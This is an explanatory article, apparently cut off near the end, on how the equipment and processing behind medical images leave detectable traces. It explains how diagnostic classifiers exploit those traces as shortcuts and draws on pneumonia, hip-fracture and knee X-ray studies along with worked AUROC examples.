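# Acquisition artifacts in medical images and why cropping or correcting datasets may not remove their signal

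## How does the way a medical image is taken leave traces in it?

Acquisition artifacts are patterns in a medical image that come from the equipment and the procedure rather than the patient's body. Acquisition means everything that happens between the patient and the stored image file: the device and its settings, the lighting, the patient's position, the reconstruction of a picture from raw measurements, and any later processing and compression. Some of these patterns are obvious, like the letters a radiographer puts in the corner of an X-ray. Others are slight differences in grain or contrast that an experienced doctor would overlook. An acquisition signal is any pattern that reveals the method, place or device used to take an image.

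These signals matter most when hospitals and companies train software to diagnose disease from images. The software learns from examples labelled, for instance, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but the labels don't identify which patterns come from the lung and which from the machine. If one machine took most of the pneumonia images, the machine and the diagnosis are correlated in the data, which statisticians call confounding, and the software can score well by recognising the machine. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease is called a shortcut, and it may fail at the next hospital. The obvious remedies are to crop out the parts of the images that reveal the machine, or to correct brightness and colour until the images look alike. These sometimes work, depending largely on where in the image the signal is and which step put it there.

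### From the patient to the file

Every imaging device needs a source. In an X-ray unit, a tube sends a beam through the patient, and the voltage across the tube sets the energies in that beam. Higher energies pass through bone more easily, so changing the voltage alone changes how strongly bone stands out from soft tissue. Filters also change the beam. An International Atomic Energy Agency handbook describes thin copper sheets that absorb low-energy rays, which are unlikely to get through the patient. The amount of radiation varies too. *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues, 2024) models the search for stray bones in chicken fillets, but the same physics applies to medical X-rays. The intensity at the detector rises in proportion to tube current and exposure time, and falls with the square of the distance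 from the tube. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses instead of a beam, and a camera uses a lamp, whose light has its own colour.

No two detectors are quite alike, because their elements differ in sensitivity and a few respond far too strongly or hardly at all. *A Ring Artifact Correction Method* describes such defects as single pixels, clusters or entire lines, always in the same place. Camera sensors have a similar problem, and *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) attributes it to small manufacturing differences in the transistors and the silicon. The pattern stays the same from frame to frame, so averaging many frames does not remove it, and dim light makes it worse. A pattern like this can act as a device fingerprint, a signal specific to one device even among devices of the same model. In *Photoacoustic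 device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found distinct fingerprints in four photoacoustic scanners of the same model, which use laser light and ultrasound to image tissue.

Raw output from a flat X-ray panel is unsuitable for display, according to the IAEA. It can contain a ghost of the previous exposure and moiré, which are fringes that appear when the lines of the anti-scatter grid (thin strips that stop stray rays) interfere with the panel's regular rows. Software therefore cleans up the image before a radiologist sees it. The system in *Study on Construction of a Medical X-Ray Direct Digital Radiography System* first evens out the sensitivity of the pixels, then applies a curve to the brightness scale, filters out speckle and raises the contrast. Another manufacturer may use different steps or strengths.

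Calibration can also go wrong on a single machine. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0* describes a case from June 2015, when a radiologist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center complained about prominent grid lines in an X-ray. The image also had white edges along skin and bone, and past experience suggested that a badly calibrated detector was probably the cause.

Computed tomography (CT) and MRI add a step, because a computer must calculate the image slices from the scanner's measurements. A CT scanner measures how much radiation gets through the body from many angles, and an MRI scanner measures radio signals. There are many defensible ways to do the calculation, and each gives the slices a different texture.

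Finally, the way an image is displayed and stored can leave traces. The display window is the range of stored values that a screen spreads between black and white; values outside it appear pure black or pure white. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, found that X-ray vendors differ in this window, in the number of grey levels they store and in the sensor's response to exposure. Radiologists also often adjust the window by hand, which adds human variation to the differences between machines.

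Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM, whose header records many of the settings used to take them. Researchers then convert the images to a more convenient format, and the conversion also leaves traces. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) resized chest X-rays to 518 pixels, reduced the grey levels to the 256 of an ordinary PNG file, and used images in which black or white boxes hid anything that might identify the patient. Compression can leave traces too, because JPEG alters pixel values that PNG would keep intact. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) compared four large public collections of chest X-rays. Before testing anything, they converted the two PNG collections to JPEG and gave all four the same compression factor.

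### A simple model of the recorded image

A short formula covers much of this chain:

recorded image = gain × (scene blurred by the device) + offset + noise

The scene is what a perfect device would record. For an X-ray, that is the pattern of radiation leaving the patient. Blur spreads each point of the scene over its neighbours, because the X-ray source has some width, light scatters inside the detector, or a lens is slightly out of focus. Gain is how much the recorded number rises for each extra unit of incoming signal. It can differ from pixel to pixel, so it is a map the size of the image. Offset is the number the detector records with no radiation, and it too can differ across the detector. Noise is whatever changes at random between two exposures of the same scene.

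Noise in an X-ray has at least two parts. The first arises because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical fluctuation is the square root of N, so a pixel with 10,000 photons fluctuates by about 1 per cent and one with 2,500 by about 2 per cent. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise, and this trace of the exposure remains even after two images are matched for brightness. The second part comes from the electronics and does not depend on the dose. Andriiashen and colleagues include both parts but apply blur after the noise, which makes neighbouring pixels fluctuate together and the grain look coarser. In real devices, some blur occurs before the noise and some after.

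Engineers can measure gain and offset. They take one exposure with the beam off (the dark frame) and one with the beam on and nothing in its way (the flat frame). The standard correction, as *Image quality evaluation of imaging skins* sets it out, is

corrected = (raw − dark) ÷ (flat − dark) × m

where m is the average of (flat − dark) and puts the result back on the original scale. The subtraction cancels the offset and the division cancels the gain. Neither touches the blur or the random noise. The flat frame is itself a noisy measurement, so small errors of gain survive the division; in CT, as *A Ring Artifact Correction Method* shows, they turn into stripes in the raw data and then into rings in the slice.

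The formula is a first approximation that doesn't account for dead pixels, ghost images left by earlier exposures, or a vendor's nonlinear brightness scale.

### Chest X-rays

The way a chest X-ray is taken can depend closely on the patient's condition. Patients who can walk usually stand with their chest against the detector while the beam enters from behind, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. Patients too ill to stand get an anteroposterior (AP) view, often from a portable unit at the bedside, with the detector behind their back. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Magnification equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to heart. It is about 1.03 in a PA view with the source 180 cm from the detector and the heart 5 cm from it, and about 1.18 in an AP view with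 plausible bedside distances of 100 cm and 15 cm.

*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) compared the two views in 112,104 images from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health, 40 per cent of them AP. After adjustment for age and sex, AP images had 3.27 times the odds of being labelled with "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The odds were 1.66 times as high for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 times as high for an enlarged heart.

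These ratios can't be read as the effect of the view, because Yayan had no measure of how ill the patients were, and software had extracted the labels from written reports, with some errors. Magnification probably explains much of the heart result. Much of the consolidation result must come from sicker people getting bedside X-rays, though lying down also changes how fluid spreads in the chest. Whatever the cause, a learning system can use the view to predict the label, because the view is easy to detect.

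This mix also varies between collections. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5 per cent of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, a widely used set from one Boston hospital, are portable AP views, because patients came disproportionately from intensive care and the emergency department.

### CT and MRI

Unlike ordinary X-rays, CT scans have values on a common scale, in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1000, but images from different scanners are still not interchangeable. Much of the difference comes from the reconstruction kernel, a filter that the computer applies while it calculates the slices. A sharp kernel brings out both fine detail and noise, while a smooth one suppresses them. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, researchers took 100 chest scans from one scanner, added noise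 to the raw data to imitate a quarter and a tenth of the dose, and reconstructed each version with three kernels. The same lung nodule had a different texture in each of the nine resulting versions of a scan.

The reconstruction kernel can also shift the measurements. *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification* reports densities of −1045.5 and −1042.5 HU with two high-resolution kernels, against −998 and −990 HU with two standard ones. The high-resolution values are lower than the density of air. The effect on software depends on the task and on which setting changes. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* found that the choice of kernel changed the share of scans with an important nodule that an AI reader caught, while slice thickness made no substantial difference.

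The cleanest way to separate differences between scanners from differences between patients is to scan the same object on every machine. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*. They used a phantom, an object of known properties that stands in for a patient, made from a stack of paper with a human abdomen printed on it in iodine ink. They scanned it on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions, with settings as close to identical as the machines allowed. When they plotted numerical features extracted from the images, the points formed clusters by manufacturer and smaller clusters by reconstruction method.

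Yet a classifier that sorted patches of the phantom's liver into four tissue types performed only slightly worse, even on a scanner absent from its training data. How well a model can identify the scanner from an image is therefore a separate question from how much the scanner helps or hurts a given task. Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy, and nearly every model got it almost perfectly right.

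MRI has more settings to vary. Hospital scanners usually have a field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The sequence, or programme of radio pulses, determines which tissues look bright. It does this mainly through the time between pulses (repetition time), the delay before the scanner reads the signal (echo time) and the angle by which each pulse tips the magnetisation (flip angle). The receiving coil is more sensitive to nearby tissue, so brightness varies gradually across the slice. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) notes that the DICOM header already records many of these choices, along with the vendor and the reconstruction settings.

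*Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (2023) tested whether a network could identify the scanner's manufacturer from a brain scan. Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues first removed the skull, corrected gradual changes in brightness across each scan, aligned every brain to a standard template, normalised the intensities and resampled everything to the same 1 mm grid. The networks still identified the correct manufacturer out of three in over 98 per cent of cases in three datasets, and in 93 to 96 per cent in a fourth. One of the first three datasets came from a study with a harmonised protocol, although its General Electric scanners used a flip angle of 16 degrees and the others used 10.

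### Photographs and tissue slides

Dermatologists photograph moles through a lighted magnifier called a dermatoscope, gastroenterologists film the gut with an endoscope, and eye doctors photograph the retina through the pupil. The colours in all three kinds of image depend on the colour of the lamp and on the camera's white balance, which scales the red, green and blue channels so that a white object looks white. In the formula above, white balance is a separate gain for each colour, and a poor setting leaves a colour cast over the whole picture. Vignetting, the darkening towards the corners that many lenses cause, is a gain that decreases away from the centre. X-ray systems that view a screen through a lens also have vignetting, as *Study on Construction of a Medical X-Ray Direct Digital Radiography System* notes.

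Polarisation is harder to undo. A polarised dermatoscope uses crossed filters to block glare from the skin's surface, which makes deeper structures visible, while an unpolarised one shows more of the surface. Two photographs of the same mole can therefore show different anatomy, and adjusting the colour will not turn one into the other.

Before a tissue slide is scanned, laboratory technicians fix the tissue, slice it and stain it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. The shade depends on the batch of stain and the laboratory's routine, and the scanner's optics, compression and file format also affect the image. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could identify the institution that supplied slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with contributions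 from more than 140 institutions. They used a network trained only on everyday photographs to turn patches of tissue into lists of numbers, then trained a small second network to identify the institution from those numbers. The second network was right 70 per cent of the time for the 24 largest contributors, and 86 per cent of the time when the first network had trained on cancer types from the same archive. Hospitals also serve different populations, and Dehkharghanian and colleagues count patient demographics among the likely causes, so stain and scanner do not explain the whole result.

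### Local marks and global traces

Some acquisition signals appear in a specific place in the image, such as letters that mark an AP or portable view, a manufacturer's name, a ruler beside a mole, or the black box over a patient's name. A person can point to these marks and, in principle, cover them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) catalogues shortcuts in medical questions that come with images, including view markers, tubes, catheters and brand text.

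Tubes belong more to the patient's treatment than to the imaging, but they mislead models in the same way. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a collapsed lung. Many training images show patients who already have a chest drain, so a model learns to detect the drain and then does worse on the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

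Global traces, such as noise texture, blur, contrast and colour cast, run through the whole image, so a small patch from the middle of the lung can contain them just as a corner can. Boland and colleagues call shortcuts of this kind diffuse, and found that diffuse and local shortcuts show up differently across the layers of a network. Some traces fall between local and global. A ring in a CT slice or a dark corner in a photograph has a definite position but covers a good part of the picture.

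### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

An image classifier is a function that turns an image's pixel values into a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "disease present". It computes the score through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Training starts with weights that produce inaccurate scores. The program scores a batch of labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling.

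Training keeps a weight that reduces the error, whether it responds to a tumour or to the grain of one scanner. Networks also tend to learn whichever pattern is easiest to pick up, which Boland and colleagues discuss as simplicity bias. In their example, a network learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. A scanner's texture can be easier to learn than disease because it covers the image, while disease can be subtle and confined to a small spot.

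Researchers test a classifier on images held back from training. Kushol and colleagues, for example, trained on 70 per cent of their scans, used 15 per cent for validation (checking progress and choosing settings) and 15 per cent for the final test, then averaged the results of five such splits. Careful teams also keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, as Dack and Dai did, so that the model cannot score well by recognising patients. But a random split copies any confounding into both parts. If one scanner took most of the diseased cases in the training images, it also took most of them in the test images, and a model that recognises the scanner instead of the disease can still score well. Such a model is less likely to pass external validation, a test on images from places that supplied none of the training data, unless the same link between scanner and disease exists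 there.

The usual measure of a model's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and the diseased patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

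A model's performance can depend heavily on how the images were acquired. Lu and colleagues trained a model to grade breast density on images from one mammography scanner and tested it on images from another manufacturer's scanner. With the full range of stored values, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. When they clipped the same images to the display window, it rose to 0.80.

A model can also reach a high AUROC by recognising only the scanner. Suppose device A imaged 80 per cent of the diseased cases and 20 per cent of the healthy ones, and device B imaged the rest. A model that scores every image from A as 1 and every image from B as 0 ranks 64 per cent of the pairs of one diseased and one healthy case correctly and ties on another 32 per cent, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. At a hospital where both devices image the same mix of patients, its AUROC would be 0.5.

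## When does a diagnostic model rely on those traces?

A diagnostic model can use the scanner as a shortcut only if it can identify the scanner from the image and knowing the scanner helps predict the label. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties detectability and utility, and proposes checking a dataset for both before training a diagnostic model on it.

An easily detected trace can still be useless for a diagnostic task. In the Swiss phantom study by Amirian and colleagues, every scanner imaged the same object, so knowing the scanner did not help distinguish one tissue type from another.

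### Measuring detectability and utility

Pavlak and colleagues measure utility as mutual information, the amount by which knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis, given the attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0.

Researchers can test whether an attribute is detectable by training a network to predict it from the image, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that the attribute is visible there. In one experiment, researchers left photographs of moles unchanged and gave each one a made-up yes/no tag that correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted the tag well above chance because they could recognise malignant moles. The test should therefore measure how well a network predicts the attribute among images with the same diagnosis. By that measure,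 the made-up tag was undetectable.

They also added real distortions to the photographs. In one experiment they applied heavy JPEG compression to 1,000 images, choosing malignant moles more often than benign ones. They then reversed the link by testing the models on a set where only the benign moles were compressed. As utility rose, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Across 36 combinations of distortion and utility, when two distortions were equally useful, the more detectable one tended to lower the AUROC more. In four of the combinations, mild compression was undetectable and the AUROC hardly changed.

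Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.424, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its utility for predicting malignancy was 0.000. The height of the original image file had a detectability of 0.887 and a utility of 0.050. File height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image, and a network could still recover it after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. Even a utility this low may matter, because when the researchers planted an artificial attribute of similar utility, they estimated that a model relying on it could lose about 0.2 of AUROC in the worst case.

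An attribute can have both properties without being a shortcut. Age also helps to predict malignancy in ISIC 2019, but it is a real risk factor for skin cancer. Pavlak and colleagues therefore left age, sex and the position of the mole out of their ranking of suspected shortcuts. Someone with medical knowledge has to separate risk factors from shortcuts, because the calculation gives no way to tell them apart.

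### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and the disease is much more common at A.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 320 | 1,680 | 2,000 |

The phi coefficient (φ) is the correlation between two yes/no variables, here the hospital and the diagnosis. To calculate it, multiply the two counts on each diagonal, take the difference, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

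φ = (300 × 980 − 700 × 20) ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000 × 320 × 1,680) ≈ 0.38

φ would be 0 if both hospitals had the same share of diseased patients, and 1 if every patient at A were diseased and every patient at B healthy. Researchers can also choose φ when they assemble a training set, as Bender and colleagues did with photoacoustic images.

Suppose a model detects only which hospital an image came from, and scores every image from A above every image from B. About 94 per cent of the diseased patients are at A and 58 per cent of the healthy ones are at B, so in 55 per cent of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, the diseased patient is at A and the healthy one is at B. The model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 43 per cent, both patients are at the same hospital, so their scores tie and the pair counts half. The model's AUROC is therefore about 0.76, although it uses no information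 about any patient's body. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A more capable model would combine the hospital with what it finds in the image, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do so:

odds of disease after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of disease are 300 to 700 at A and 20 to 980 at B, so they are 21 times as high at A. If an image contains a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of disease is 81 per cent at A and 17 per cent at B, and both figures are correct on these data.

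A random split between training and test images reproduces this imbalance. If a researcher holds back a fifth of the images, the test set will have about 60 diseased and 140 healthy patients from A, and 4 diseased and 196 healthy from B, and the model that uses only the hospital will score about 0.76 again. Repeating the split will give similarly misleading scores, and a bigger test set will only make the estimate more precise. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital would show that the model can't distinguish diseased from healthy patients within either one.

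### Easy cues and hard ones

Detectability and utility make a shortcut possible, but how much a model relies on it also depends on how hard the disease is to find. In the two-hospital example, a model that gives every patient the overall 16 per cent chance of disease has an average training error (cross-entropy) of 0.63 bits. Learning to identify the hospital lowers the error to 0.51 bits, and only evidence of the disease itself can remove the rest. The hospital may be most of what a model learns if that evidence is faint, but it adds almost nothing if the evidence is obvious enough for the model to learn it and bring the error close to zero.

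*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used artificial data to vary separately how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. When the less reliable feature was easy enough to extract, networks relied on it more than on the more reliable one. This bias toward easily extracted features was stronger in deeper networks and small in purely linear models.

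In another of their experiments, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the smaller shape's colour. These were toy images, but the result supports the idea that a scanner's texture is easy to learn because it covers the whole image.

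An easy cue also slows the learning of a harder one. *Complexity Matters* (2024), one of several works on this in general machine learning, reports that networks learned the real feature more slowly when the false one was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. They did eventually learn the real feature, in a separate group of neurons. According to a survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the false ones. This is often the case in diagnosis, because a scanner marks all its images in much the same way, while a disease looks different in each patient.

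Making a cue harder to see may not stop a model from relying on it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models often still learned a degraded texture as long as it predicted the label. They did better when the texture stayed visible but predicted the label less reliably early in training. This benefit quickly disappeared with further training on data where the texture predicted the label.

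Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data or everyday photographs. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland et al. (2024) found a correlation in medical images between a shortcut's visual complexity and how much a model relies on it.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known real case resembles the two-hospital example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. The pneumonia label was positive in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

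A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH test images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. The hospital was also useful for diagnosis, since ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as models trained on each hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). The pooled score was higher largely because it included comparisons of pneumonia patients at Mount Sinai with healthy patients at the NIH.

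The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied no training data. This was far below its internal test score of 0.931, but above the 0.725 and 0.756 that the single-hospital models scored in Indiana. The ranking of the three models is uncertain because only 39 Indiana images were labelled with pneumonia. Still, there is no sign that pooling the data made the model worse for Indiana's patients, although it did make the internal test much too optimistic.

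The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes five artificial datasets built to isolate the effect of unequal disease rates. Each contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every dataset, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. The last two columns below list the scores from the preprint. The φ values and the AUROC for the hospital alone are calculated from the pneumonia rates.

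| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | φ (Mount Sinai and pneumonia) | AUROC, hospital alone | AUROC of model, pooled test | AUROC of model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | −0.22 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

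When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is well established and occurred regardless of the direction of the imbalance. The fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap.

φ depends on how common the disease is, so a low φ for a rare disease can be misleading. In the most unequal datasets in the table, φ is only 0.22, but predicting the disease from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, the same as in the two-hospital example, where φ is 0.38.

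The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network could identify without error which of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards and which from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues found only afterwards that the two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed.

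### Hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from a single health system, Mount Sinai. They also collected five facts about each patient (such as age, body mass index and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's procedures (such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority). They could predict all 19 from the image better than chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model.

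Fifteen of the 19 attributes were associated with fracture. The other four were associated with it on at least one scanner but not overall, so an attribute can be useful within part of a dataset even if it isn't useful across the whole.

A model for detecting fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. To find out what explained this performance, researchers kept the model the same and changed the test set. For each X-ray with a fracture, they picked one without that was as similar as possible on a given list of variables. If the model was detecting broken bone, matching on the scanner or the department should have made little difference to the AUROC.

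| How the X-rays without fractures were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model was no better than chance (95 per cent confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, which many researchers would have considered careful, had revealed almost none of the model's reliance on the other variables. In a separate comparison, the hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

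This was a weak model, however. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's output to ten numbers per image. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. Only 572 of the training images had a fracture. This setup made it much easier for the model to pick up differences between scanners than signs of a fracture.

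They ran the same kind of test on a much stronger model, built by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale's team had twice as many training images, a higher fracture rate and better labels, and their system first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. The Adelaide data also had fewer variables to match on and weaker links between fracture and hospital procedures. Any of these could explain the different result, but it is consistent with the idea that a model relies little on shortcuts when it can find the disease easily.

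### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, tested the opposite extreme by training models to predict labels with no visible evidence in the images. As Witherspoon (2025) describes in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 people from a five-site arthritis study, in which participants had reported what they ate and drank. They trained one standard network to predict who avoided beer (AUROC 0.73) and another to predict who avoided refried beans (AUROC 0.63).

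Knee X-rays don't show whether someone drinks beer, so the models must have used something that goes along with drinking it. According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research* (2024), the team suspected race, gender, the city and the model of X-ray machine. Koback, Hill and colleagues showed that the city is detectable. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), they identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays in the same collection with over 95 per cent accuracy, and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between centres. But sex affects the size and shape of bones, and men and women may well differ in how much beer they drink, so we can't attribute the whole 0.73 to acquisition signals.

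When the researchers removed differences in manufacturer or site, the models picked up other subtle patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* calls the attempts to remove such differences "only marginally successful". A dataset can contain several attributes that are somewhat useful for prediction, and removing one leaves the others.

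The same network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues cautioned that a model's ability to learn a variable doesn't prove that it uses that variable for another task. University of Washington researchers had already looked at which cues models use when they audited COVID-19 models for chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

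### Is the hospital legitimate information?

A model's reliance on these traces can be reasonable, since doctors use context too. A doctor at hospital A is right to suspect the disease more often than a doctor at hospital B, and a model that ignored the difference would give worse probabilities at both. Hermann and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier for their artificial data gives some weight to a cue that is correlated with the real one. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system making diagnoses entirely on its own can benefit from contextual information, whether or not anyone knows it is using it.

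Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, analysed an entry to a competition for detecting knee problems in MRI scans. Subtracting each scanner model's average score from the scores of its images lowered AUROC against expert radiologists' labels by 0.038 to 0.049. Kooklan concluded that the scanners' averages differed mostly because they had imaged different patients, and that the correction had removed real information. Only 58 scans had expert labels, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

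Using the scanner to estimate the probability of disease works only while the link between hospital and disease stays as it was in the training data. Suppose the model recognises hospital A by its scanner, and hospital B buys the same one. The model will now give B's patients A's odds of disease, which are 21 times too high for them. The patient at B with the shadow on the image, whose true probability of disease is 17 per cent, gets 81 per cent. The purchase causes this error even though the patients haven't changed, and the staff who bought the scanner may not know the model exists. A hospital could cause a similar error by sending its sickest patients to a different room.

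Even if nothing changes, the information does harm when someone counts it twice. A radiologist who believes the model's score reflects only the image will adjust it for how common the disease is locally. In the two-hospital example, a model trained on the pooled data has already made that adjustment. Its score at hospital B makes the shadow look like weak evidence, with an apparent likelihood ratio of about 1.1 instead of 10. If the radiologist then applies B's low odds again, the probability falls from the correct 17 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a patient who needed another test may go home without it.

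Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting. When they combined the image model's score with facts about the patient as if the two were independent, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but AUROC measures only ranking, and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities can suffer much more.

Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from also doesn't help with many of the decisions doctors make. A doctor at hospital B deciding which of twenty X-rays to read first gains nothing from a model that recognises hospital B, because all twenty came from there. A developer who advertises the pooled AUROC of 0.76 as skill at reading images is making a false claim, even if the model's probabilities are correct.

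Finally, the difference between hospitals may lie in the labels rather than the patients. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their software marked a Mount Sinai image as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the gap between 34.2 and 1.2 per cent therefore comes from how the images were labelled. Kooklan found a small version of the same problem. Adding each scanner group's usual rate of a finding to the model's scores raised agreement with the radiologists' written reports by 0.003, but the change in agreement with the experts ranged from −0.003 to +0.002, too little to distinguish from zero. A model that learns how often a hospital's radiologists report a finding will do well on that hospital's reports without being any better at detecting the disease.

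Where the hospital's disease rate is useful, developers can supply it as a separate input that staff can see and update. Badgeley and colleagues favour such models because doctors can see how much of a prediction comes from the image and how much from everything else. However, the image part may still detect the scanner, which would make that separation incomplete.

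## How can the traces be found in a dataset or a model?

If a network can identify the scanner from the images, they contain an acquisition signal, but a diagnostic model may not rely on it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the signal, or weaken its link with the disease, and see whether the model's diagnoses get worse.

### Identifying the scanner

The most direct test is to train a network to predict which device produced each image. Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, tried this on 782 CT scans of the head from two Boston hospitals, half from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens. They chose patients of similar age and sex for both manufacturers, so that the network could not score well just by picking up differences between the two groups of patients. They also gave it three random slices of each scan in random order, to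 stop it relying on a particular part of the anatomy. A small network with three layers of filters correctly identified the manufacturer of 98 to 99 per cent of the test scans and never misidentified a Siemens scan.

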